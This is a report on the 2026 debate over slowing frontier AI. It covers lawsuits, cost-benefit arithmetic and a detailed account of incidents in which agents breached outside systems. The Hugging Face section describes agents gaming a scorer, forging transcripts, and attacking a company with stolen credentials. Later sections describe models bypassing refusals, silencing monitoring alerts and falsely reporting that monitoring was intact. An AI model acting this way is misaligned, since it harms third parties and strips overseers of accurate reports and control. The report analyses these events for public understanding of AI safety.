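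The two sides also prefer different tools. Amodei wants to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, whereas the AI Futures Project would rather cap the compute that companies may use for AI research. Unlike a cap, blocking a model would require the government to judge its risk first, and Lifland considers the science of risk assessment too immature to prevent disputes over such decisions. He still supports giving the government the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own work.

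Lifland likes Amodei's proposal to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones, but he wants a longer wait. His group modeled the rule's effect under the generous assumptions that it would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. In their forecast, the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both figures are medians of very wide ranges.

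Mowshowitz objects to both the size of Amodei's plans and the reasoning behind them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good practice and moderate caution can make AI safe. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he sees little benefit in a race that raises other companies to those standards while also drawing them towards superintelligence. He adds that Anthropic could set the same example from second place.

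### Appeals to governments and courts

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, now wants governments to act against recursive self-improvement in particular. Its policy director, Brakel (2026), wrote *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* on 28 September in response to a joint call by heads of state for control of frontier AI. He endorsed a demand from Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, that countries press companies to limit the practice immediately. He also asked for binding, independent oversight and investment in hardware that could verify a future agreement between China and the United States. He warned governments not to shield the companies from legal liability in return.

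The statement does not specify which uses of AI the limit should cover. Anyone turning the demand into a rule would have to decide where harmless assistance ends, and Amodei's waiting period is one attempt to do that.

On 12 November four American non-profits, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They asked for an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current one (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*).

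They sued under Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unfair competition. They argue that the companies violate the state's policies on the safe development of frontier AI, on public nuisance and on unauthorised access to computers. They also cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report, adds that the groups say they were harmed themselves because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat.

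Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. The complaint cites Amodei's 2025 estimate of a one-in-four chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly", and a stock-market filing in which Anthropic said the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such admissions make it hard for the companies to call the danger imaginary. But the plaintiffs still have to persuade a judge that fears about future systems justify stopping work now, and that a state law on business practices is the right way to do it. When the groups filed the suit, Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond.

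The order would hold each company to its own best model, so companies that are behind could not catch up. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have unreleased models far stronger than their public ones, and if those counted as their best current models, the order would let the companies release them.

Some states have made narrower requests, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and a court order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

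### What would let development resume

| Who | What they would restrict | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Improvements to training algorithms | Security, governance and risk management strong enough for a later slowdown to work |
| AI Futures Project | AI research and development | High confidence in how to build such AI safely, or failed talks with a China set on racing |
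| Future of Life Institute | Use of AI to improve AI | Completion of "the research to make it safe" |
| The four non-profits | Any model beyond a company's current best | No condition in the order as Athrappully describes it |
| The eight states | Self-improving models at OpenAI | Assurance that the models are aligned with human values |

Christiano's condition is the easiest to test, at least in part, because a company can hire people to try to steal its secrets. It is also the most modest, since meeting it would not show that superintelligence was safe to build. He expects developers would probably have to slow down again as AI took over more of the research.

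The institute and the eight states want solutions to problems that researchers have not solved, and the AI Futures Project wants high confidence in those solutions. None of them has said what evidence would be enough, and only the states have chosen who would judge it, by going to court. A restriction on those terms could last indefinitely. Its supporters can reply that nobody should build such systems until someone can show they are safe. Only the AI Futures Project also accepts a reason to resume that is unrelated to safety. Under Plan B, American companies would resume work if China refused to stop.

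## The case against slowing down

President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown within hours of Amodei's September essay. When reporters in Ireland asked whether the AI industry should slow down or face more regulation, he said he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins". Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026) reports that he also said "very negative forces" were raising things "that won't happen". The next day he called the fears "a hoax" in a live phone call with Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer. Huang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also oppose an industry-wide slowdown.

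Trump mainly fears losing to China. He also sees AI as the source of American prosperity, and told critics of AI and data centres "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" (Business Today, *Don't kill the Golden Goose*). But he doesn't reject every safeguard. Amodei noted that the White House's voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. Trump seems to object more to binding limits on speed than to outside checks.

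Huang's position doesn't depend on China. He told CBS News that the United States should go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", while never shipping unsafe products, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia CEO urges rapid AI development despite safety concerns*. He put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. Weeks earlier, he had said that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control, as Dina (2026) pointed out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. The two statements are consistent if Huang thinks the companies have their systems under control, but Pachocki isn't confident that they do.

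### The price of a year's delay

Amodei himself provides the best material for the argument that delay would lead to deaths. In September he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right about the benefits, any delay to the most capable systems would mean some people die who would otherwise have lived.

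How much safety would a delay have to buy to be worth that? The following calculation gives a rough answer. Its assumptions are round numbers chosen for illustration and are not forecasts:

1. About 60 million people die each year. Advanced AI would eventually prevent 20 million of those deaths a year.
2. A one-year delay postpones every cure by exactly one year, so it costs 20 million lives.
3. The catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive. People not yet born don't count.

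Dividing 20 million by 8 billion gives 0.0025. The delay therefore saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by more than 0.25 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.75%. Changing one assumption at a time moves that threshold:

| Change to the assumptions | Fall in risk needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
| The lost economic growth is as bad as the lost cures | 0.5 |
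| The catastrophe kills one person in ten | 2.5 |
| Years of life count instead of lives: a cure adds 10 years, the catastrophe takes 40 from each victim | About 0.06 |
| During the extra year, other disasters that AI would have prevented have a 0.1% chance of killing everyone | 0.35 |

The last row reflects an objection in McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). Superintelligent AI could protect people from other threats to humanity's survival, such as engineered organisms, so delaying it leaves them exposed for longer. He concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if the danger from AI is large compared with all the others, and to increase it if the danger from AI is relatively small.

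Most of the disagreement is about the size of the risk. On Christiano's September estimate of a 15% risk over three years, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it removed a sixtieth of that risk, assuming a takeover would kill everyone, or a sixth if it would kill one person in ten. If the risk is zero until 2030, as Huang believes, no delay is worthwhile. Someone who accepts a risk of even a few per cent will find it harder to argue against a short delay, because they have to show that researchers would achieve very little with the extra time.

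The same arithmetic gives less support to an indefinite stop. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that the benefits of AI could justify the risks only if the risks were negligible, and suggests a level below 0.001% per century. That standard is too strict if only people now alive count, because once the remaining risk falls below 0.25%, another year's delay would lead to more deaths than it could prevent, even if it removed the risk entirely. The standard makes more sense for people who also count the generations that extinction would prevent, as the paper does. Either way, each further year of delay has to reduce the risk enough to justify the wait, and researchers may learn less in the tenth year than in the first.

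### Better security instead of slower research

Another argument is that the incidents of 2026 show poor computer security, which companies can fix without slowing their research. For example, Google's Gemini model accidentally gained internet access during a security test and entered the systems of three real companies, which a properly sealed test would have prevented. Google said the model stopped each intrusion when it recognised that the systems were real, and that the company did not consider this misalignment, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. Some people go further and deny that any of the agents were "rogue".

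Such repairs don't fully resolve Amodei's worry about a more capable swarm with the same faults. Better security limits what an agent can reach but not what it tries to do, and a more capable agent is more likely to find a way past it. Huang's rule against shipping unsafe products wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack either.

Security work also takes time. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, but it still postponed a training run to better protect its next model's weights. If a new model would be ready before the repairs are finished, the company has to slow down to finish them. The security argument is strongest against limits imposed on every company because one of them set up a test badly.

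### Leaving safety to competition and the courts

In a post on 15 September, Zuckerberg argued against a coordinated slowdown, saying that every AI company already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models at a safe pace. He said customers won't want agents that disobey them, so a company that neglects alignment will fall behind, and a company whose models cause harm faces "significant" liability. As evidence, he cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait (Mathur 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He added that Meta uses independent evaluators and devotes most of its compute to products instead of self-improving AI.

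This argument is partly right, since customers do notice when an agent ignores their instructions. But they can't easily notice a model that has learned to hide its cheating from its developers, and they don't bear the harm done to others. Hugging Face, for example, suffered from a test that served OpenAI's purposes. Meta's own example was a delayed release rather than pacing.

Another weakness of liability is that it usually works after the damage is done. A few weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, according to *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement shows that lawsuits can be very expensive for a large company, but it came only after years of alleged harm. The threat of lawsuits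 is weaker for a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law and add regulation. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, he also says that obeying the new rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued.

### Rules that protect the companies already ahead

David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's chief adviser on AI, said Amodei's September proposal smacked of "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. The argument is that a rich company can easily pay for audits, evaluators and waiting periods, while a newcomer has to cover the same costs from a much smaller budget. Sacks told companies frightened by their own unreleased models to slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

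The rules that Anthropic proposed in June were written to avoid some of this. They would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, observed that Amodei has repeatedly said the law should spare smaller companies away from the frontier. A small start-up would pay nothing. A challenger would become subject to the rules just as it became a serious competitor, but by then it would be spending enough that a team of evaluators would be a minor expense.

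Amodei's proposed waiting period, by contrast, would apply to models that significantly advance the frontier, so it would slow the leader most and give others time to catch up. One online critic accused Amodei of wanting the law to hold back faster competitors. That accusation and the charge that Anthropic is protecting its lead can't both be true at once, but either aim could suit Anthropic, depending on whether it was ahead at the time.

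A private agreement among the leading companies is more worrying than a public rule. Amodei wants the government to let competitors coordinate on a slower pace, which antitrust law might otherwise forbid. He argues that companies should set standards together in the meantime because "passing laws can take time", according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. But companies that agree to improve their products more slowly also save money and leave their customers worse off. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. An exemption would be easier to defend if it covered only named safety measures and a public body could end it.

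### A regulator with the power to stop AI

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects to the proposed regulator. Freedom Bunker (2026), a website hostile to Amodei's plan, quotes him calling the plan "Skynet with a press office." His complaint is that Amodei writes at length about making AI behave as intended but never explains how to do the same for officials with a "kill switch". Those officials could favour one company, punish another for its politics, or keep the best models for the government.

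There is a real danger that a president would misuse the power to stop AI models, but presidents already have that power without Amodei's proposed law. In June 2026 the White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for about two weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It used export control law, Garekar writes, because the United States had no AI-specific safety law. In September, Trump boasted of "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" and mocked Amodei, whose company he would be judging, by name.

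A law could limit this power by stating the grounds and procedures for using it. Amodei wants the authorities to follow a clear process before they block a model's release, training or internal use, and would let states impose stricter rules than the federal government's, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Stricter state rules would give more officials power over AI companies, which would worsen the problem Le Pogam describes.

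Anthropic had earlier drafted a bill with much stronger limits on the regulator. Only the Commerce Department could have asked for a halt, and a federal judge would have had to order it. The model would have had to pose an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These limits would have protected companies well against arbitrary officials. They would also have made it hard to stop a model whose danger was serious but uncertain, as is usual with new models.

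### Whether the warnings are marketing

A company that warns its product is dangerously powerful is also claiming that the product is powerful. The sceptical blog Tech Trenches traces such warnings to 2019, when OpenAI said GPT-2, built by a research team Amodei led, was too dangerous to release in full. The blog also compares the timing of Anthropic's 2026 warnings with the company's product releases and share listing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, listed its shares on 19 November, and announced its training delay on 30 November. Its shares rose about 7% that morning, though an index was adding the stock that day and funds had to buy it.

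The author admits that he can't prove anyone timed the essays. Their timing is weak evidence, because Anthropic's prospectus describes a continuous, overlapping schedule of releases, so almost any essay would fall close to a launch. The November essay did have one commercial effect that looks like good advertising. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own for security reasons and that Claude had sped this up, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, Mynavi News reported.

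Against these gains, Anthropic can set several costs, some easier to check than others.

| Cost Anthropic says it accepted | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Held Mythos back from February to June 2026, probably losing much of a lead of several months | The release dates, but not the size of the lead |
| Moved a pretraining run from November to January | The prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, but the dates come only from Anthropic |
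| Waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Nothing yet; Anthropic hasn't said that anyone will check |
| Moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow | Only Anthropic's account |

The second cost is probably genuine, because the prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors, and a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties. It also warned that safety measures could reduce revenue. The prospectus came out on 26 October, five weeks before the essay, which makes it harder to argue that Anthropic missed its schedule and invented a noble reason afterwards. Still, a delayed training run doesn't reduce this quarter's sales. Holding Mythos back probably cost more, because that model was finished and ready to sell.

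Sincere people and marketers can issue the same warning, so the best test is whether a company does things that would make no commercial sense if it didn't believe what it said. It could hold back a finished product when the money matters most, let outsiders publish whether it kept its promises, or ask for the same law in private as in public. Anthropic's record is mixed. It held back Mythos but released two models just before its listing. It let METR study its research but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing that evidence would have revealed commercial secrets and shown others how to go faster, according to The Indian Express.

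The draft bill is the most awkward evidence. Politico revealed in October that Anthropic had been promoting it in Congress. The bill would have set a high bar for stopping a model and overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Within days Anthropic promised to change the wording on state law, and Amodei's November essay asked for a much stronger law. If Anthropic now lobbies for the stronger version in private, the suspicion will be much weaker.

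Having a commercial interest in an argument doesn't make someone wrong, even if it can explain why they speak. Sacks suggests that AI companies want to slow down because they fear lawsuits over a damaging cyberattack. But a company that fears those lawsuits must think an attack is possible, and Zuckerberg is counting on the same fear to keep AI safe. Opponents of a slowdown have interests too, since Nvidia sells more chips when AI companies build faster. Altman said in September that OpenAI would wait until the following year to sell its shares while it concentrated on safety. Some of the people giving warnings have left the companies that would profit from their warnings. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, saying that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all".

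## Have AI agents already acted against instructions?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had told to attack one target program broke into a real company, Hugging Face, instead. OpenAI had told each agent to use one particular flaw and said it would fail any agent that used another approach. Hundreds of them attacked the company, and some wrote in their reasoning that this was outside their task. Two long accounts published on 26 August give unusually detailed evidence: OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members wrote the second with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, after six days on OpenAI's premises.

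### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each target program protects a hidden piece of data, the flag, and an agent proves its attack worked by submitting the flag. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, to find out the most its models could do. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for many days.

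About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups, and that it never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using with safeguards that weren't used in the test.

The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks have no solution, because the target program can't be exploited through the specified flaw. In OpenAI's own runs, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

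### How 1,200 agents came to work together

OpenAI meant to isolate each agent in its own sandbox, but the agents shared an internal service that supplied software packages. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used that service to leave a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on what METR calls an unsanctioned message board. They set up personal mailboxes and rules for vetoing each other's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

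*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), reports that the agents needed only four hours to find a cheat that worked on every task. It let them calculate the flag without attacking the target. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check the transcript of each agent's actions and fail any agent that had obtained the flag the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so an agent could have submitted the calculated flag and received full marks. The agents instead spent the next several days trying to get around the check they expected, and attacked Hugging Face as part of that effort.

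One agent with a very large budget did much of the organising. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. It assigned other agents to work on replacing the targets with easier ones, altering transcripts and tampering with the grading. Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them, so organisers recruited agents with little budget left and sometimes pressured them.

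In the self-sacrifice that Amodei found alarming, the agents gave up a chance at a good score. Many thought they had already lost that chance because they had seen the flag by illegitimate means. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But others passed on discoveries or helped with tasks when they had nothing to gain.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return data it should have kept private, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

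METR classified the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. Most had several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| A broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An AI model did the classifying, and the investigators had no time to check it closely, so the order is more reliable than the exact numbers. Many agents had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help them and joined hoping to find something useful.

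The attack then faded, and nobody has established why. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the main organisers. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. By then the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

### The agents that held back

METR describes one agent that worked out that another had uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face, and refused to take part in what it called malicious activity. A different agent realised that it could shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines and held off for ethical reasons, but kept using stolen credentials. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the agents did not send the email.

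These misgivings rarely changed the outcome. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." No agent alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. They dropped the idea because reporting wasn't part of their task or because they saw no easy way to do it, and some posted their concerns on the message board instead.

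METR doesn't say how many agents refused. Some of the roughly one in ten that stayed out may have been busy with something else.

### Hiding the evidence

At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contain a successful forgery, in which the agent ran a different command from the one recorded or changed the result. All the forgeries METR found were small tests, but its investigators could not rule out subtler ones, which would be hard to detect.

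The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers, and METR's searches found only a few weak cases, such as an agent that labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics. Most agents also described their cheating in reasoning that people could read. Christiano's account of agents that covered their tracks is therefore right about the scorer, but there is much less evidence that they tried to hide from people.

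### What OpenAI missed, and what the agents took

The behaviour was more than two months old by then. In May, agents in training had begun leaving one another notes in the same internal service, and on 26 May an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call decided not to stop the run. On 4 July heavy agent traffic knocked the service offline. OpenAI took it down, repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, a day before the agents started the new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some of the signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

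Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity, and the following day the company found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible nine days after the attack began, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel those credentials and was told that they had already been cancelled.

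The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, collected passwords and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They gained administrator-level access to one group of machines. They also changed a private code repository, but the change never reached a live product. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had also got into four other outside services, according to *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026).

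Agents also gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure on 19 July. In a separate test that day, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Staff later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

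### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI set the dates that METR and Redwood could investigate, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted how short the period was. The three organisations agreed on seven questions. Six closely resemble questions that METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The investigators did not examine the events in May, the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report objected that OpenAI had demanded "extremely restrictive terms" and then taken credit for an independent investigation. He wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US agency investigating air crashes has.

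There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They say they can't rule out that it misled them. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also admits that, while editing the report, it considered the risk that a harsh one would discourage companies from inviting investigators again.

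Even so, its data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, so its account of what they did is fairly reliable, though its explanation of why they did it depends much more on OpenAI. METR wants future inquiries to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check that the developer's fixes address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026).

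### How training can reward cheating

OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reported. OpenAI traces the agents' tendency to cheat to reinforcement learning, which can produce it in four steps:

1. The scorer can check only some signs of success, such as whether the answer matches.
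2. Among the model's many attempts at a task, a few find a route to a high score that skips the work, such as copying the answer from a file the developers thought was out of reach.
3. The scorer can't tell these attempts from honest ones and rewards them equally.
4. Training makes whatever happened in the rewarded attempts more likely, including general habits such as searching the surroundings for unguarded tools.

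Rare cheating can grow quickly in this way. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard task. In 980 it works honestly and succeeds 5% of the time, which earns 49 rewards. In the other 20 it uses a shortcut that works 90% of the time, which earns another 18. Cheating accounts for 2% of the attempts but 27% of the rewards. If the next round had the same mix as the rewarded attempts, 27% of it would be cheating, and in the round after that 87%. Real training changes the model in much smaller steps, but in the same direction. On an impossible task, honest work never succeeds, so only cheating is rewarded.

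OpenAI found examples in its own records. One agent, asked to recreate a software library without seeing the original, gained access to the original, copied it exactly and received a reward. Another had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the page had no control for that. It took over the machine it was running on, changed the time directly and was also rewarded. Such probing became more common over a training run that helped produce the main model in the attack. The agents also exchanged messages at a fairly steady rate, but the more serious kinds, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, increased sharply. OpenAI thinks this developed from training in which it had rewarded agents for cooperating through an official tool.

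Penalising cheating affects only the cheating that somebody detects. Suppose a model cheats 100 times, 90 times plainly and 10 times in disguise, and a monitor catches 90% of the plain cheats and 20% of the disguised ones. Nine plain cheats and eight disguised ones still get rewarded. The penalty helps, because it cuts successful cheating by 83%. But disguised cheats now make up nearly half of the successful ones, up from a tenth, and training strengthens disguise as well as cheating.

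The same can happen to a model's written reasoning. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when they penalised a model too heavily for writing about its cheating, it learned to leave out its intentions and still cheated at a significant rate. OpenAI therefore tries not to train on what models write in their reasoning, which may be why the July agents were so frank. Those agents started forging transcripts because they wrongly believed a scorer would read them, so expecting a penalty can be enough to make a model hide what it did.

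### Other incidents

The Hugging Face attack is the largest known case, but there are many others. Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, the earliest in April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The British government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of its own tests.

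OpenAI has disclosed the most cases. In June, one of its agents got past the access controls of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files, The Hacker News reported in *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). The investigation found no patient records among them. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü reported in *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* that agents also entered sites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commerce Department without permission. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reported that two months after the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI was still trying to establish everything its agents had done. That same day, the company announced that agents had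 posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on outside websites.

In October OpenAI disclosed four more cases, all from June, and rated two of them critical (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The Romanian site Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* gives the details. In one critical case, a model that was supposed to look up public information got into an organisation's internal system, made changes there and kept its access after somebody reversed them. It downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data and didn't tell its evaluators. In the other, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government site that had refused its request. Ethical doubts appeared several times in its reasoning, but it carried on. A third model used a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online to pay for a purchase, reasoning that the money was probably abandoned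 and somebody would steal it anyway.

These cases combine mistakes by people with choices by models, and it helps to look at the two separately.

| Case | What people had set up badly | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Impossible tasks, a shared service that linked the agents, tests restarted after incomplete repairs | Attacked a company outside its task |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Misconfigured tests | Broke into real systems |
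| Google's Gemini, three companies | Accidental internet access | Entered real systems; stopped, according to Google, on recognising them |
| Cryptocurrency payment | No wallet supplied for the purchase | Spent somebody else's money |
| Hospital-bed data | No fault reported | Found a way round a refusal |

Careful testing would have prevented some of these cases and made others less likely, but it would not have changed how the models behaved after a refusal or after they had doubts. If Google's account is right, its model faced the same kind of faulty test and stopped.

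Simulations allow a cleaner comparison because the testers control the conditions. The AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with OpenAI's cyber filters turned off. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked, completing a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Astra's higher rate may reflect greater skill as much as greater willingness, because the figures count only completed attacks.

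Two agents interfered with OpenAI's monitoring in early October, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI reveals how its own AI agents bypassed safety monitoring*. One had instructions not to send messages while it searched a staff chat channel, and took this as a reason to silence automatic alerts to the security team. The other left out a program's monitoring while moving it to a new system, then falsely told the user that the monitoring was still there.

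In December the search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous AI agent that was trying to get the company's cloud credentials, and related attacks succeeded at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). Nobody has shown that the agent was acting against instructions. A person may have sent it, which would make the attack misuse.

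It is hard to tell from the published cases how common such behaviour is, partly because a company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. Manifold Security, an AI security company, had counted 59 public incidents by 30 October in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that companies took a median of 70 days to disclose them and named the exact model and version in only 12% of cases.

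### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Press reports soon called the July agents "rogue", which suggests machines turning against their makers. The objection to this word is that the agents were software pursuing a badly specified score. In late July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn’t know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. OpenAI had said its models acted without malicious intent, and Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". No investigator has found an agent planning to harm people or pursuing an aim unrelated to its task or its fellow agents.

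OpenAI's later experiments also partly support this view. When it repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software its customers' models normally use, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. The results, which the company calls preliminary, suggest that the behaviour depends heavily on test conditions.

But METR's transcripts, which came out a month after Fortune's article, show that many of the agents knew they were hacking and that it was outside their task. A badly specified score also doesn't explain everything they did, because some helped others by giving up their own chances. OpenAI's own summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls the actions misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

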